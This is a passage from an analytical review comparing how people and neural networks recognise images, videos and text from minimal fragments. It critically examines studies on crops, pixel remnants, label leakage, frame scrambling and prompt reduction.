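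Other researchers had already found that networks can change their answer when an object moves slightly. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether this explained their result, using a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They enlarged its pooling regions, the areas within which the network keeps only the strongest response and discards its location. When they moved a 12-pixel image around on a black background, the share of one-pixel moves that changed the answer fell from 75% to 10%. But when they shifted a 12-pixel crop across a photograph, about 65% of positions remained fragile. Shifting a crop removes one row or column of pixels and adds another, and this slight change in the evidence seems to cause the fragility.

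### People on the network's crops

To test whether the same small changes affect people's recognition, Srivastava and colleagues took 40 random pairs of crops from the ImageNet search. In each pair, the network recognised one crop but not a slightly altered version of it. A separate group of 20 people on Mechanical Turk saw each version and chose from ten broad labels, such as "dog", "boat" and "vegetable". People's success rates on the two versions differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56.

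The test compared a share of people with a single network's confidence, and it also gave people the easier task. A network that confuses a spaniel with other animals can stop giving the right answer when the crop changes, but a person can answer "dog" for both crops.

Chance may also account for much of the human figure. Srivastava and colleagues do not say whether 14.5 is the average fall or the average difference regardless of direction. If it ignores direction, sampling error alone would produce about 10 to 13 points with 20 people per image, assuming between half and four fifths of them choose the right label. If it is the average fall, chance differences would mostly cancel out over 40 pairs, and people really would find the altered crops somewhat harder.

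The choice of pairs in the 2016 experiment favoured a large human gap, whereas these 40 pairs favour a large network gap because a network's answers differed on them. A second network might show a much smaller gap on them too, but Srivastava and colleagues did not report testing one.

The test shows that a network's breaking points are mostly not breaking points for people. It is weaker evidence about whether people recognise the crops at all, because a difference of 14.5 points could be a fall from 90% to about 75% or from 25% to about 10%. The published examples suggest that people often recognise the larger crops, which can contain much of the object.

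### Six pictures in common

Srivastava and colleagues also searched six of the pictures from the original human experiment for minimal images. At the same crop size, people had an average of 5.3 minimal images per picture and the network had 13.4. The human average of 15.1 from the original search covers all sizes. The human minimal images tended to centre on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head and wing, while the network's crops of the eagle contained mostly background.

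The difference in number is hard to interpret. The network search tried every position, whereas the human search tried only corner crops of patches people had already recognised. If the 13.4 also includes crops the network got wrong before the shrink, as the definition allows, only about half of them were sufficient.

To compare locations, the researchers used maps of where the minimal images lay. They divided the area marked on both maps by the area marked on either, and the result was below 6% for every picture. This fits the examples, but it may exaggerate the disagreement because the network maps mark each crop with a single pixel at its centre. Two crops of 20 × 20 pixels whose centres are two pixels apart share 90% of their area, but their marks do not overlap.

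More overlap would not guarantee agreement either. Kelly and colleagues found that two networks of different designs needed nearly the same pixels from a photograph of a home theatre, but one classified them as "home theater" and the other as "television".

### Fifty-one pixels

The sharpest contrast between people and networks comes from Carter and colleagues, who used scattered pixels. They ran BackSelect on each CIFAR-10 photograph and kept only the 5% of pixels that it hid last, about 51 out of 1,024. Networks trained on ordinary photographs classified these remnants about as accurately as the originals:

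| Network | Whole photographs | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% |

The networks were also slightly more confident on the remnants than on the whole photographs. Part of this success is expected, because the search selected pixels that preserved each network's own answer, but it is surprising that so few pixels were enough.

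Four volunteers then tried to classify remnants of 100 photographs, ten from each category. The networks had classified all 100 correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers knew the ten categories but had no examples to practise on. They saw the versions with 5% of the pixels first, then those with 30% and 50%, so that seeing an easier version could not help them classify a harder one. Their accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People score about 94% on the complete photographs.

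Carter and colleagues call this problem overinterpretation, meaning that a network treats pixels that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a category. They suggest that the volunteers beat the 10% expected from guessing because colour gave them a hint. Blue pixels, for example, could be sky and so point to an aeroplane, a bird or a ship.

On ImageNet, the fragments that sufficed for Inception v3 averaged about 9% of the photograph and often lay near its borders. For a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network depends heavily on backgrounds.

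The individual examples are troubling, but the concentration of fragments at the borders is weaker evidence, because the faster search that Carter and colleagues used on ImageNet also favoured the edges of CIFAR-10 photographs. Kelly and colleagues used a different search, and they cite earlier work in which the fragments it found almost always overlapped the outline people had drawn around the object. Carter and colleagues also report no human test of the ImageNet fragments, so the only measured human failure is on the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs.

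### A second network as the baseline

To tell whether the fall from 94.8% for a network to 19.2% for people reflects a large difference between human and machine vision, we need to know how well another network would do with the same kind of fragment. Carter and colleagues' paper contains the numbers for this baseline. They gave the remnants selected with one ResNet18 to a replicate (a second ResNet18 with a different random start) and to networks of two other designs.

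| Who classified the selected 5% | Correct |
|---|---|
| The ResNet18 used in the search | 94.8% |
| A replicate of it | 25.8% |
| A ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| A VGG16 | 27.5% |
| People (fragments from all three designs) | 19.2% |
| Guessing | 10% |

Subtracting the 10% expected from guessing leaves 9.2 points for people and 15.8 for the replicate:

(19.2 − 10) / (25.8 − 10) = 9.2 / 15.8 ≈ 0.58

People therefore recovered a little over half as much as a network that differed from the original only in its random start. Accuracy fell by 75.6 points from the original network to people and by 69 points from the original network to its replicate, so most of the apparent gap between people and machines also appears between two nearly identical machines.

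The ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different image samples. The volunteers saw 100 photographs that the networks had classified with high confidence, and the fragments they saw came from earlier versions of all three designs. The replicate classified all 10,000 test photographs, using fragments from a single ResNet18. The volunteers' photographs were probably easier than average, so the replicate might have scored higher on them, which would lower the ratio.

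Four people is also a very small group. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the average for people in general could plausibly lie between about 12% and 27%. That range includes the replicate's 25.8%, so it remains possible that people do as well as a second network.

The replicate, which had the same design and training as the original network, recognised these fragments no better than networks of other designs did. The fragments seem to depend more on the quirks of one trained network than on its design. If a person's failure to recognise them proved that people and the network had different concepts, the replicate's failure would come close to proving that the two networks did too.

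Human fragments transfer much better. New viewers in Gruber and colleagues' experiment recognised 80% of the human minimal images at first sight. However, the human search had already discarded any crop that worked for only a few people. An equivalent search for networks would keep a fragment only if at least half of a group of replicates recognised it. Such fragments would also be fairer to show to people.

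### Are the selected pixels real signals?

Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels reflect real patterns in the photographs, not just an oddity of one network's confidence. Their main evidence is that new networks trained only on these pixels were about as accurate as networks trained on complete photographs.

The objection is that the choice of pixels can itself reveal the first network's answer. Suppose the search keeps pixels from the top half of the photograph whenever that answer is "ship", and from the bottom half whenever it is "deer". A new network could then label every remnant correctly by learning to infer the first network's decision from the position of the pixels, whatever their colours.

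Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leakage for tests that keep or remove the most important pixels and then retrain. Let C be the category, M the mask (the record of which pixels stayed) and x′ the masked image. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

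The left side is the information the masked image carries about the category, which limits how accurate a new network can become. The first term on the right is the information the pixel values add once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask carries on its own. The last term corrects for overlap. It is zero if a network can work out the mask from the masked image, so the mask's information then counts in full. Working out the mask is easy when every hidden pixel has the same grey value.

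The effect can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the black-and-white masks of CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. With the most revealing type of mask, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on complete photographs. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists further studies that found problems when gaps are filled with a fixed value. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still includes a separate test to guard against leakage.

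Rong and colleagues did not test masks from BackSelect, and the smallest share of pixels they kept was 10%. Their result shows that leakage could explain the high accuracy of Carter and colleagues' retrained networks, but not that it does. The retrained networks' own scores offer a clue:

| Source of the selected 5% | Source network | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
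| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depends mainly on which network selected the pixels and very little on which network learned from them. A ResNet20 trained on complete photographs scores 92.5%, but one trained on 51 pixels selected by a ResNet18 scores 94.9%, almost exactly the ResNet18's own score. Carter and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that the signals are valid for any network design. One would also expect these results if the new networks had learned to recover the first network's answers, including its mistakes. Comparing the networks' errors on each photograph would help decide between these explanations.

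The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. An Inception v3 trained on selected pixels gave the right category as its first answer more often than one trained on random pixels, but had it among its top five answers slightly less often (83.7% against 85.4%). A selection that mainly indicates one answer would raise first-answer accuracy and do little for top-five accuracy. If the selected pixels held more information about the object, both should probably have risen.

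As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels that supported the category the network predicted rather than the true one, so that they would not add information about the right answer to photographs the network had misclassified. But the selection still adds information about the prediction, which is nearly always the true category if the network is right 95% of the time. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a selection based on the predicted category can make that category look more likely than it is.

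### What survives the objection

Hiding the mask removes some of the leakage. Rong and colleagues filled each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise, so that a network could not easily tell original pixels from filled ones. For one selection method, this lowered the accuracy of networks retrained on the most important tenth of the pixels only from 76.9% to 72.8%. Filling the gaps with an image-generating network lowered it to 68.7%. Most of the accuracy therefore did not depend on an obvious mask.

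This is only a partial reply, because hiding the mask does not hide every effect of the selection. In a photograph of a deer beside a lake, a search run for "deer" might keep brown pixels, and a search run for "ship" might keep blue ones. Both colours are in the photograph, but the choice between them reveals the first network's answer even if nobody can tell where the gaps were. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) covers such cases with a broader definition. A selection method leaks the label if knowing that it chose these features changes the probability of the label.

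Two of Carter and colleagues' results avoid the problem. A random choice of pixels cannot reveal anything about the category, so the 50% to 54% accuracy of the networks trained on random pixels shows that even 51 pixels hold a lot of information. The replicate's 25.8% accuracy also cannot come from a code learned from the masks, because the replicate had trained only on complete photographs. Ordinary ResNet18s scored about 10% on random remnants, no better than guessing. The selected pixels therefore carry some evidence that a second network can use, but far less than the retraining results suggest.

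Leakage also does not affect the original finding that the pixels suffice for the network that selected them, because that finding does not depend on retraining. It is still unproven that most of the pixels' power comes from patterns in the photographs that any good classifier could pick up.

### A fairer display for people

Scattered pixels are an unfair way to show evidence to people. A network receives the exact colour and position of all 51 pixels, while a person sees a few coloured dots on a plain background, with no edges or surfaces to group them into an object.

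The volunteers were about 26 points less accurate on photographs with half of the pixels masked than on complete ones. Yet Rong and colleagues report that adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs correlate at 0.89, so a computer could reconstruct much of a half-masked photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from missing parts of the object, but much of it is probably due to the speckled display.

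Practice also affects accuracy. Training a ResNet18 on random remnants raised its accuracy on them from about 10% to 51%, without showing it any more pixels per image. The volunteers had no comparable practice. An experimenter could let people practise with feedback on other photographs, and could fill the gaps smoothly before showing the images to people and the network. They would then need to check that the network still gives its original answer on the filled images.

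Connected regions are easier for people to interpret. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides a photograph into connected shapes and estimates how much each one contributes to a network's decision. In a test with 43 people, participants tried to identify the object in ImageNet photographs masked by this method or one of three others, and were right 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the method. However, the masked photographs were not minimal fragments. People can recognise a dog when most of it is visible, even if the network needs much less of it.

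Other recent studies also cover only part of the exchange. A 2025 study by Kelly and colleagues did not test its networks' fragments on people. In one of its examples, the best networks mistook a grey fox for a hyena, and none of their fragments included the black-tipped tail that a person might look for. A 2026 study by Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues tested the other direction by giving a network the smallest video crops that people recognise.

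Square crops are a practical way to complete the test. The experimenter would find the smallest sufficient crops for one network, then show them to new people and to several replicates of the network, using the same list of categories for everyone. If the replicates recognised most of the crops and people recognised few, the result would indicate a difference between people and that type of network. If the replicates also failed, the result would reflect the one network used to select the crops more than its type.

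## Running the comparison on video

An experimenter can crop a video, which removes part of the scene, or drop frames, which removes motion along with whatever those frames showed. Shuffling the frames keeps every frame intact and destroys only the sequence of events.

Frame order matters more for recognizing some actions than others. Played backwards, a clip of someone opening a drawer shows someone closing it, but a clip of someone washing a plate looks much the same. If a model has anything like the human concepts of these actions, shuffling the frames should affect its answer for the drawer much more than for the plate.

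### The smallest videos that people recognise

Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman, in *Minimal videos* (2020), extended the still-image search to video. They started with 18 short clips of everyday actions, such as rowing, mopping and playing the violin. From each clip they took two to five frames about half a second apart, cut the same region of 50 × 50 samples from each frame, and played the result as a grey loop at two frames a second. At every step they made the same five cropped or blurred versions as in the still-image search, plus versions with one frame missing. Thirty people saw each version and had to describe both the action and the object. About 4,000 people took part, and again nobody saw two versions of the same kind of action.

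The search found 20 minimal videos. More than half of the observers recognised each one, but no reduced version reached that rate. Each had two frames of about 20 × 20 samples on average, or about 800 samples in total, compared with more than 13 million pixels in the average original clip.

| What people saw | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| Original clip | 94% |
| Minimal video | 71% |
| Minimal video, cropped or blurred further | 28% |
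| Both frames side by side, without motion | 27% |
| One frame alone | 16% |

Removing one of the two frames also removes half of the samples, so the side-by-side version tests whether people failed because they missed something that only the lost frame showed. When they saw both frames at once, recognition was still only 27%, little better than the 21% for the more recognisable frame of each pair. The pixels were the same as in the minimal video, so the 44-point drop in recognition came from the lack of motion.

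Motion could help by showing how an arm travels or by making the arm visible against the background. The second effect seems to matter. Ben-Yosef and colleagues pointed to 31 parts in five of the minimal videos and asked people to name them. The average success rate was 77%, and it fell by 29 percentage points when a frame was missing. In the mopping video, 52% of people could name the stick, but at most 19% could in the reduced versions. An object doesn't have to move to be a stick, so motion must have helped people to see it.

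These results concern motion. Minimal videos cannot show whether people need events in the right order, because a loop of two alternating frames is the same forwards and backwards.

People could also make up for missing frames with extra pixels. In a violin clip, a single frame of 14 × 14 samples was unrecognisable, but one of 20 × 20 was enough. Two 14 × 14 frames hold 392 samples and one 20 × 20 frame holds 400, so people needed about the same number of samples either way. In six examples, adding one more frame made videos recognisable again after they had become too small. A model might need a different mix of pixels and frames from the one in a particular minimal video, yet still recognise other combinations that people recognise.

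### Networks on the minimal videos

Ben-Yosef and colleagues first tested networks trained on full clips from the same collection. One 3D convolutional network, whose filters span several frames as well as an area of the picture, named none of the 20 actions correctly, and a larger network named one. The test inputs were two tiny grey frames that look nothing like the training clips, so these failures are weak evidence about how the networks use motion.

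The researchers then retrained a 3D network, C3D, to separate minimal videos of rowing from other tiny clips. It did well on random examples. They also collected 30 clips that it had wrongly classified as rowing, and it ranked these above most of the real rowing clips. A poor result was inevitable because these clips were chosen from the network's own errors. But people confused none of them with rowing, so the clips contained enough information to distinguish them from it.

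To measure the recognition gap, the researchers set the network's acceptance threshold to match the human rate, as in the 2016 study, so that it accepted 78% of the minimal rowing videos. They also tested VGG19, a network for still images, by scoring each frame separately and keeping the higher score.

| Reduction | People | C3D | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping or blurring | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
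| Removing a frame | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

(The paper's summary table swaps the two rows, but its text makes clear which is which.)

C3D rejected every single-frame version, so its rate fell from 78% to zero. This drop appears to match people's sensitivity to motion, but the network may have been rejecting noise instead. C3D rejects any clip without movement, so the researchers had paired each single frame with a frame of random noise.

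VGG19's gap does not depend on motion either. If the network accepts a minimal video, it must accept at least one of the two frames by itself. If the researchers tested both frames of each video, the network would accept at least 39% of the single frames, and the gap could not exceed 0.39. VGG19 came close to that limit even though it cannot detect motion. A drop after removing a frame is therefore poor evidence that a model uses motion, unless the experimenter adds a control like the side-by-side display.

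The 0.02 for cropping is more informative, because C3D accepted cropped versions that most people could not recognise almost as often as it accepted the minimal videos. But this test covered only rowing, with ten minimal videos, and the network only had to accept or reject that one action.

### Kitchen videos from the actor's view

Later experiments used EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of videos that people filmed with head-mounted cameras during everyday kitchen tasks. *Human vs. Machine Minds* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Epic-ReduAct, which contains 36 of these videos and thousands of cropped versions. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues (2026) added versions with the frames out of order. A companion study, *Seeing Just Enough* (Rybansky, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account of the human experiment.

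The researchers used a network called MOFO to choose the videos. They called a video easy if MOFO gave the right label with more than 60% confidence, and hard if the right label was not among its top five. People then described 237 of these videos, and the researchers kept 18 easy and 18 hard ones that people described consistently. They included nine of the hard videos because MOFO had mislabeled them as "take", "open" or "put".

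The researchers selected the videos by whether MOFO had succeeded on them, so "hard" means hard for MOFO and partly reflects its particular mistakes. People described the easy and hard videos with about the same consistency. The selection also makes the average result for any similar network depend on the chosen half-and-half mix of easy and hard videos, so that average may not hold for kitchen videos in general.

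The search had eight levels, counting the starting video as level 0. Each step produced four overlapping crops, one from each corner. Each crop removed 40% of the image at the first step and 30% at later steps, but kept all the video's frames in place. About 20 people saw each crop and typed the action and the object in up to three words. The researchers used language models to judge whether each answer was close enough to the right one. The cropping experiment had 3,800 participants, and the scrambling experiment had another 560.

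Rybansky and colleagues report 474 minimal clips, which covered 3.6% of the original frame on average. Some may not be truly minimal, because the researchers did not test every crop. To limit the number of tests, they assumed that people would not recognise certain crops that overlapped with ones people had already failed to recognise. They made this assumption for 2,393 of the 5,077 crops they list as unrecognisable.

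Recognition fell by an average of 37 points from a minimal clip to its smaller crops. Rybansky and colleagues compare this with drops of about 43 points for minimal videos and 57 for still images. They suggest that richer scenes may offer more substitutes for a lost detail. But the 57, unlike the other two figures, counts only the worst reduced version of each image, so the fairer comparison is between 37 and 43.

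### A model that changed little

Both comparisons used Side4Video, a model that combines a fixed image network with a small trainable network that handles changes over time. It was trained on 67,179 other kitchen clips. It takes eight evenly spaced frames and gives each verb a confidence score. Unlike people, it did not have to name the object.

The two papers differ on whether cropping helped or hurt the model. Five actions occur only among the easy videos or only among the hard ones, which allows a direct comparison of the papers. In the table, a positive number is a fall in percentage points.

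| Action | Videos | People | Model, 2025 paper | Model, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on | Easy | 31.1 | −16.4 | 19.4 |
| Cut | Easy | 36.6 | −2.7 | 1.2 |
| Insert | Hard | 40.0 | −0.02 | 0.4 |
| Peel | Hard | 38.2 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Serve | Hard | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two papers' human figures agree, but their model figures have opposite signs wherever they are not zero. The 2025 paper counts how many clips pass the matched threshold before and after cropping, while the 2026 paper takes only the minimal clips that pass and averages how much the model's confidence falls from those clips to their smaller versions. The 2026 measure is more likely to show a fall because it starts from clips with high scores.

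The 2026 paper also describes the model's gaps as mostly negative, but only two of the 14 actions have negative gaps. Its summary table gives an average of −0.037, but the gaps for the 14 actions average about +0.038, so the sign in the table is probably wrong. The data support a small average change in the model's performance, but not the claim that cropping usually helps the model.

Even the small size of the change is hard to interpret. The three actions that occur only in hard videos have gaps of almost exactly zero, with very little variation, most likely because the model's confidence in the right verb was already near zero and could barely fall. For "turn on", which the model presumably recognised better, the 2026 figure is well over half of the fall for people.

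Cropping raised the model's confidence in the correct action for some individual clips. In a video of someone putting an object down, its confidence in "put" rose from 39% for the minimal clip to 56% for a smaller crop that people could not recognise. That crop showed less than 2% of the object, about 29% of the hand and 22% of the surrounding objects. The model answered "close" for another crop of a "put" video, which kept most of the hand and object but lost 96% of the surrounding objects.

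Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues conclude that the model relies on context such as sinks and counters. But "put" was one of MOFO's common wrong answers, and if Side4Video also tends to answer "put" when little is visible, it would be right about these clips by luck. An experimenter could check how often Side4Video answers "put" to equally small crops of other actions.

Across all the crops, the model went from right to wrong 866 times and from wrong to right 257 times. In the full experiment, the human search stopped after each failure, so it could not have found similar recoveries in people. People rarely recovered in a pilot test.

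### Frames out of order

To test the role of order, the researchers divided each minimal clip into five blocks and rearranged them so that no two neighbouring blocks stayed together. Each block lasted roughly half a second, and the movement within it was unchanged. Recognition fell below 50% for 345 of the 474 clips (73%), and the average fall was 25 points. The abstract of the 2026 paper describes people as "robust" to scrambling, which is true only in comparison with cropping.

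The 73% is somewhat inflated. If 55% of all people could name a clip, fewer than half of a new group of 20 would name it about one time in four, even without scrambling. A second test of the clips in their original order would have measured this effect, but the papers don't describe one. Still, the effect is unlikely to explain most of a 25-point fall.

The model's average again hides large differences between actions:

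| Action | Fall in people, points | Fall in Side4Video, points |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Take | 26.7 | 15.5 |
| Open | 23.6 | 14.4 |
| Close | 32.4 | 3.6 |
| Peel | 31.3 | 0.1 |
| Wash | 14.4 | −7.5 |

Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues describe the model as largely indifferent to order. That fits "peel" and "wash", but not "turn on", "take" or "open". They also separated actions that should depend heavily on sequence, such as opening and pouring, from the three that should not: washing, cutting and peeling. The model's confidence fell by about 5 points for the first group and rose by about 3 for the second, as one would expect if it uses order where order matters. This difference remained significant when the researchers averaged the clips from each of the 36 videos, but the human difference did not remain significant (p = 0.06).

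Scrambling also affected the model more than people, because its eight frames were spread over five blocks. With only one or two frames from each block, the model lost most of the continuous movement that people could still see.

Frame order also often matters little in tests of vision-language models, though these tests use whole videos rather than minimal clips. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), 38 of 41 comparisons showed no clear advantage for the true order. In one, a model answered 37% of questions correctly with the frames in order, 40% with the frames shuffled and 17% with no frames at all. *Moment-Video* (2026) reports that shuffling lowered three models' scores by 2 to 8 points, while removing the frames that showed the key event lowered them by 8 to 15. Shuffling reduced one model's accuracy at counting repeated events from 21% to 11%,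 but it did not hurt any model when the question was only whether something had happened.

A model that ignores order on one set of videos may still be able to use it. According to *ORDO* (2026), shuffling lowered some models' scores by about 9 points before they were trained on tasks that depend on order, and by 24 to 30 points afterwards.

*Time Blindness* (2025) describes the opposite extreme, videos whose content is visible only in the changes between frames. Three people identified about 95% of them at 20 frames a second and none at one frame a second. Four vision-language models of that time identified none at any frame rate. Those models could not have passed an exchange test on such videos, however well they recognised ordinary scenes.

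### Hands or objects

Rybansky and colleagues also measured how much of the hand, the handled object, other objects and the background remained in each crop, along with seven visual properties such as motion and the strength of edges in different directions. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to tell minimal clips from unrecognisable crops at similar levels of reduction.

Measurements of the handled object and the edges helped the classifier most. In the easy videos, minimal clips showed 12% of the object's original area on average, compared with 8% in unrecognisable crops. In the hard videos, the figures were 23% and 13%. Minimal clips also showed more of the hand, but this did not help the classifier significantly. The researchers suggest that seeing a hand does little to identify the action because every kitchen action involves one, whereas seeing a tap or a milk carton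 rules out most actions.

The task may have exaggerated the object's importance, because people had to name the object as well as the action. The classifier was right only 60% to 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so these measurements miss most of what makes a crop recognisable. The hand's shape and grip may matter too, but the study measured only the hand's visible area. The same measurements could not predict which clips people would fail to recognise after scrambling.

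Eye movements support the emphasis on objects. In *Primed for Action* (2026), Rybansky, Rahmani and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 36 people and found that the position of the handled object predicted their gaze much better than the position of the hand did. They also briefly showed people a frame from the original video before each clip. This raised accuracy on minimal clips to 78%, compared with 57% after an unrecognisable version of the frame. The frame could have given away the answer, but the result confirms that people need a larger fragment when they don't know what to expect.

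*Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers digitally painted out either the hands or the objects. Two models, LaViLa and Helping Hands, lost more accuracy without the hands than without the objects. This looks like the reverse of the human result, but those tests used otherwise complete videos. A direct comparison would paint out the hand or the object in the minimal clips and show the same edited clips to people and models.

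### A search on the model's side

The Epic-ReduAct comparison tested the model only on crops from the human search. As with still images, the model may still have sharp breaking points of its own even if the average gap on these crops is small.

The missing search is practical to run. Taking four corner crops of each video, then four of each crop, for seven rounds makes 21,845 versions per video including the starting one, or about 786,000 for all 36 videos. Side4Video, the only model that Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues tested, could process them without new observers. The search would have to continue past failures, because in 257 recoveries the model recognised a smaller crop after failing on a larger one. People and replicates of Side4Video could then try to recognise the smallest clips that were sufficient for the original model.

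## Running the comparison on text

With text, an experimenter deletes words as long as the model's answer stays the same, then asks people to answer from the words that remain. People can still read each word, so they are at less of a disadvantage than when they see only scattered pixels.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test on a large language model. Recent work has shortened the text given to these models, or given people and models the same partial text. The experiments in which people read the text left after a model's own search are from 2018 to 2022 and used much smaller models.

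### What large language models can do without

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a search that deletes parts of few-shot prompts, which demonstrate a task with a few worked examples. On average, the search removed 65% of the characters without changing the content of the output. It removed 86% and 79% of the prompt for two models with about 70 billion parameters, but only 52% for one with 8 billion. Worked examples mainly show what the task is, and a larger model may be able to identify the task without them, so these results do not mean that larger models need less evidence for the same conclusion.

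Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, had language models rewrite 60 prompts as briefly as possible. The prompts averaged 128 words, and the rewrites were 4% to 25% as long, depending on the model and method. At 4%, an average prompt would be about five words. The outputs still scored about 0.89 for similarity to the originals, but the measure, BERTScore, tends to be fairly high for any two pieces of English prose. The rewrites can also contain new words, so they aren't fragments of the original prompts. The same model wrote and read the short versions, so a person might not understand its shorthand. Juston and colleagues leave human studies to future work.

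Smaller cuts reveal little about how people and models differ. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) found that most models did as well on four tasks with the least important 20% of the prompt removed as with the full prompt. But it also notes that people can often follow telegraphic text.

Models may also need words for reasons unrelated to meaning. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting every "the" had almost no effect on question answering, while deleting "a" made it worse. The paper tentatively suggests that models use the positions of uninformative words for intermediate calculations. If so, a model's smallest sufficient text could include words that a person doesn't need, even if both understood the passage in the same way.

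*CAVEWOMAN* (2026) offers a set of text reductions that would suit both people and models, because they depend only on grammar. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first level removes words such as articles and prepositions, leaving "Where did Broncos practice Super Bowl?" The second keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, so it drops "Where", and the third leaves "Broncos Super Bowl". An experimenter could give each version to people and to models and record the level at which each group starts to fail.

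Such a test would have to stop models from answering from memory. A model that has read about the Super Bowl may be able to answer a question about it without the accompanying paragraph. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) avoids this by asking about invented people and things. It also describes strings that look like noise to people but language models can use, so text that is sufficient for a model may be unreadable to people.

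The closest recent comparison with people is *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), which held live quiz contests between human teams and models. Clues to each answer appeared one at a time, from hard to easy. A team's first correct answer marks the shortest opening sequence of clues that suffices for that team. People were less accurate than the models, but their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Because the clues came in a fixed order, the contests could not show whether one of the later clues would have been enough on its own.

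### Questions cut down to a word or two

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues searched for the shortest sufficient text on three tasks and tested the results on people. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. The researchers shortened the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence, and left the rest of the input whole.

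They defined the importance of a word x_i as the confidence that the model loses without it:

g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x_−i)

Here y is the model's original answer and x_−i is the text without word i. The program estimated each word's importance from a gradient, deleted the least important one, and repeated these steps as long as the answer stayed the same. To find shorter remainders, it explored as many as five promising deletions at once. Unlike SIS, it did not replace deleted words.

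Feng and colleagues cut SQuAD questions from an average of 11.5 words to 2.3, SNLI sentences from 7.5 to 1.5, and VQA questions from 6.2 to 2.3. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One of their examples shows how a question loses its meaning along the way. The paragraph states that the Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model's answer is "Stanford University" at every step:

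| What is left of the question | Confidence in the answer's first word | In its last word |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
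| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The search first removes "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team. The model may simply have matched "practice" in the question to "practiced at" in the paragraph. The model ranks answers by the product of the two confidences, which is 0.80 for the full question, 0.84 for "Where did practice Super?" and 0.20 for the last line. The result therefore also depends on the rule for sufficiency, since a threshold of 0.7 on this product would have stopped the search one step earlier.

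To test people, the researchers took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the original text and another saw the shortened version. The last column of the table gives the results after retraining.

| Task | Original text | Shortened text | Shortened text, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
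| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

(The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers. The others are percentages correct.)

When people compared the model's shortened text with an equally short random selection of words, they preferred the model's about half the time on SQuAD and SNLI, and 62% of the time on VQA.

The SNLI figures are hard to interpret because deleting words can change the right answer. In one example, the first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second describes two men dancing there. The model answers "contradiction", and still does when the second sentence is cut to "dancing". A person could reasonably say that "dancing" follows from the first sentence, but this would count as an error. Cropping a picture rarely causes this problem, since "horse" is still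 the right answer for part of a photograph of a horse.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training had not taught the models to be unsure about meaningless text. Another explanation is that the remaining words do predict the answer in these datasets. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, call a dataset "cheatable" if a model can score highly from only part of the input. SNLI is an example, because patterns in its second sentences reveal many of the answers.

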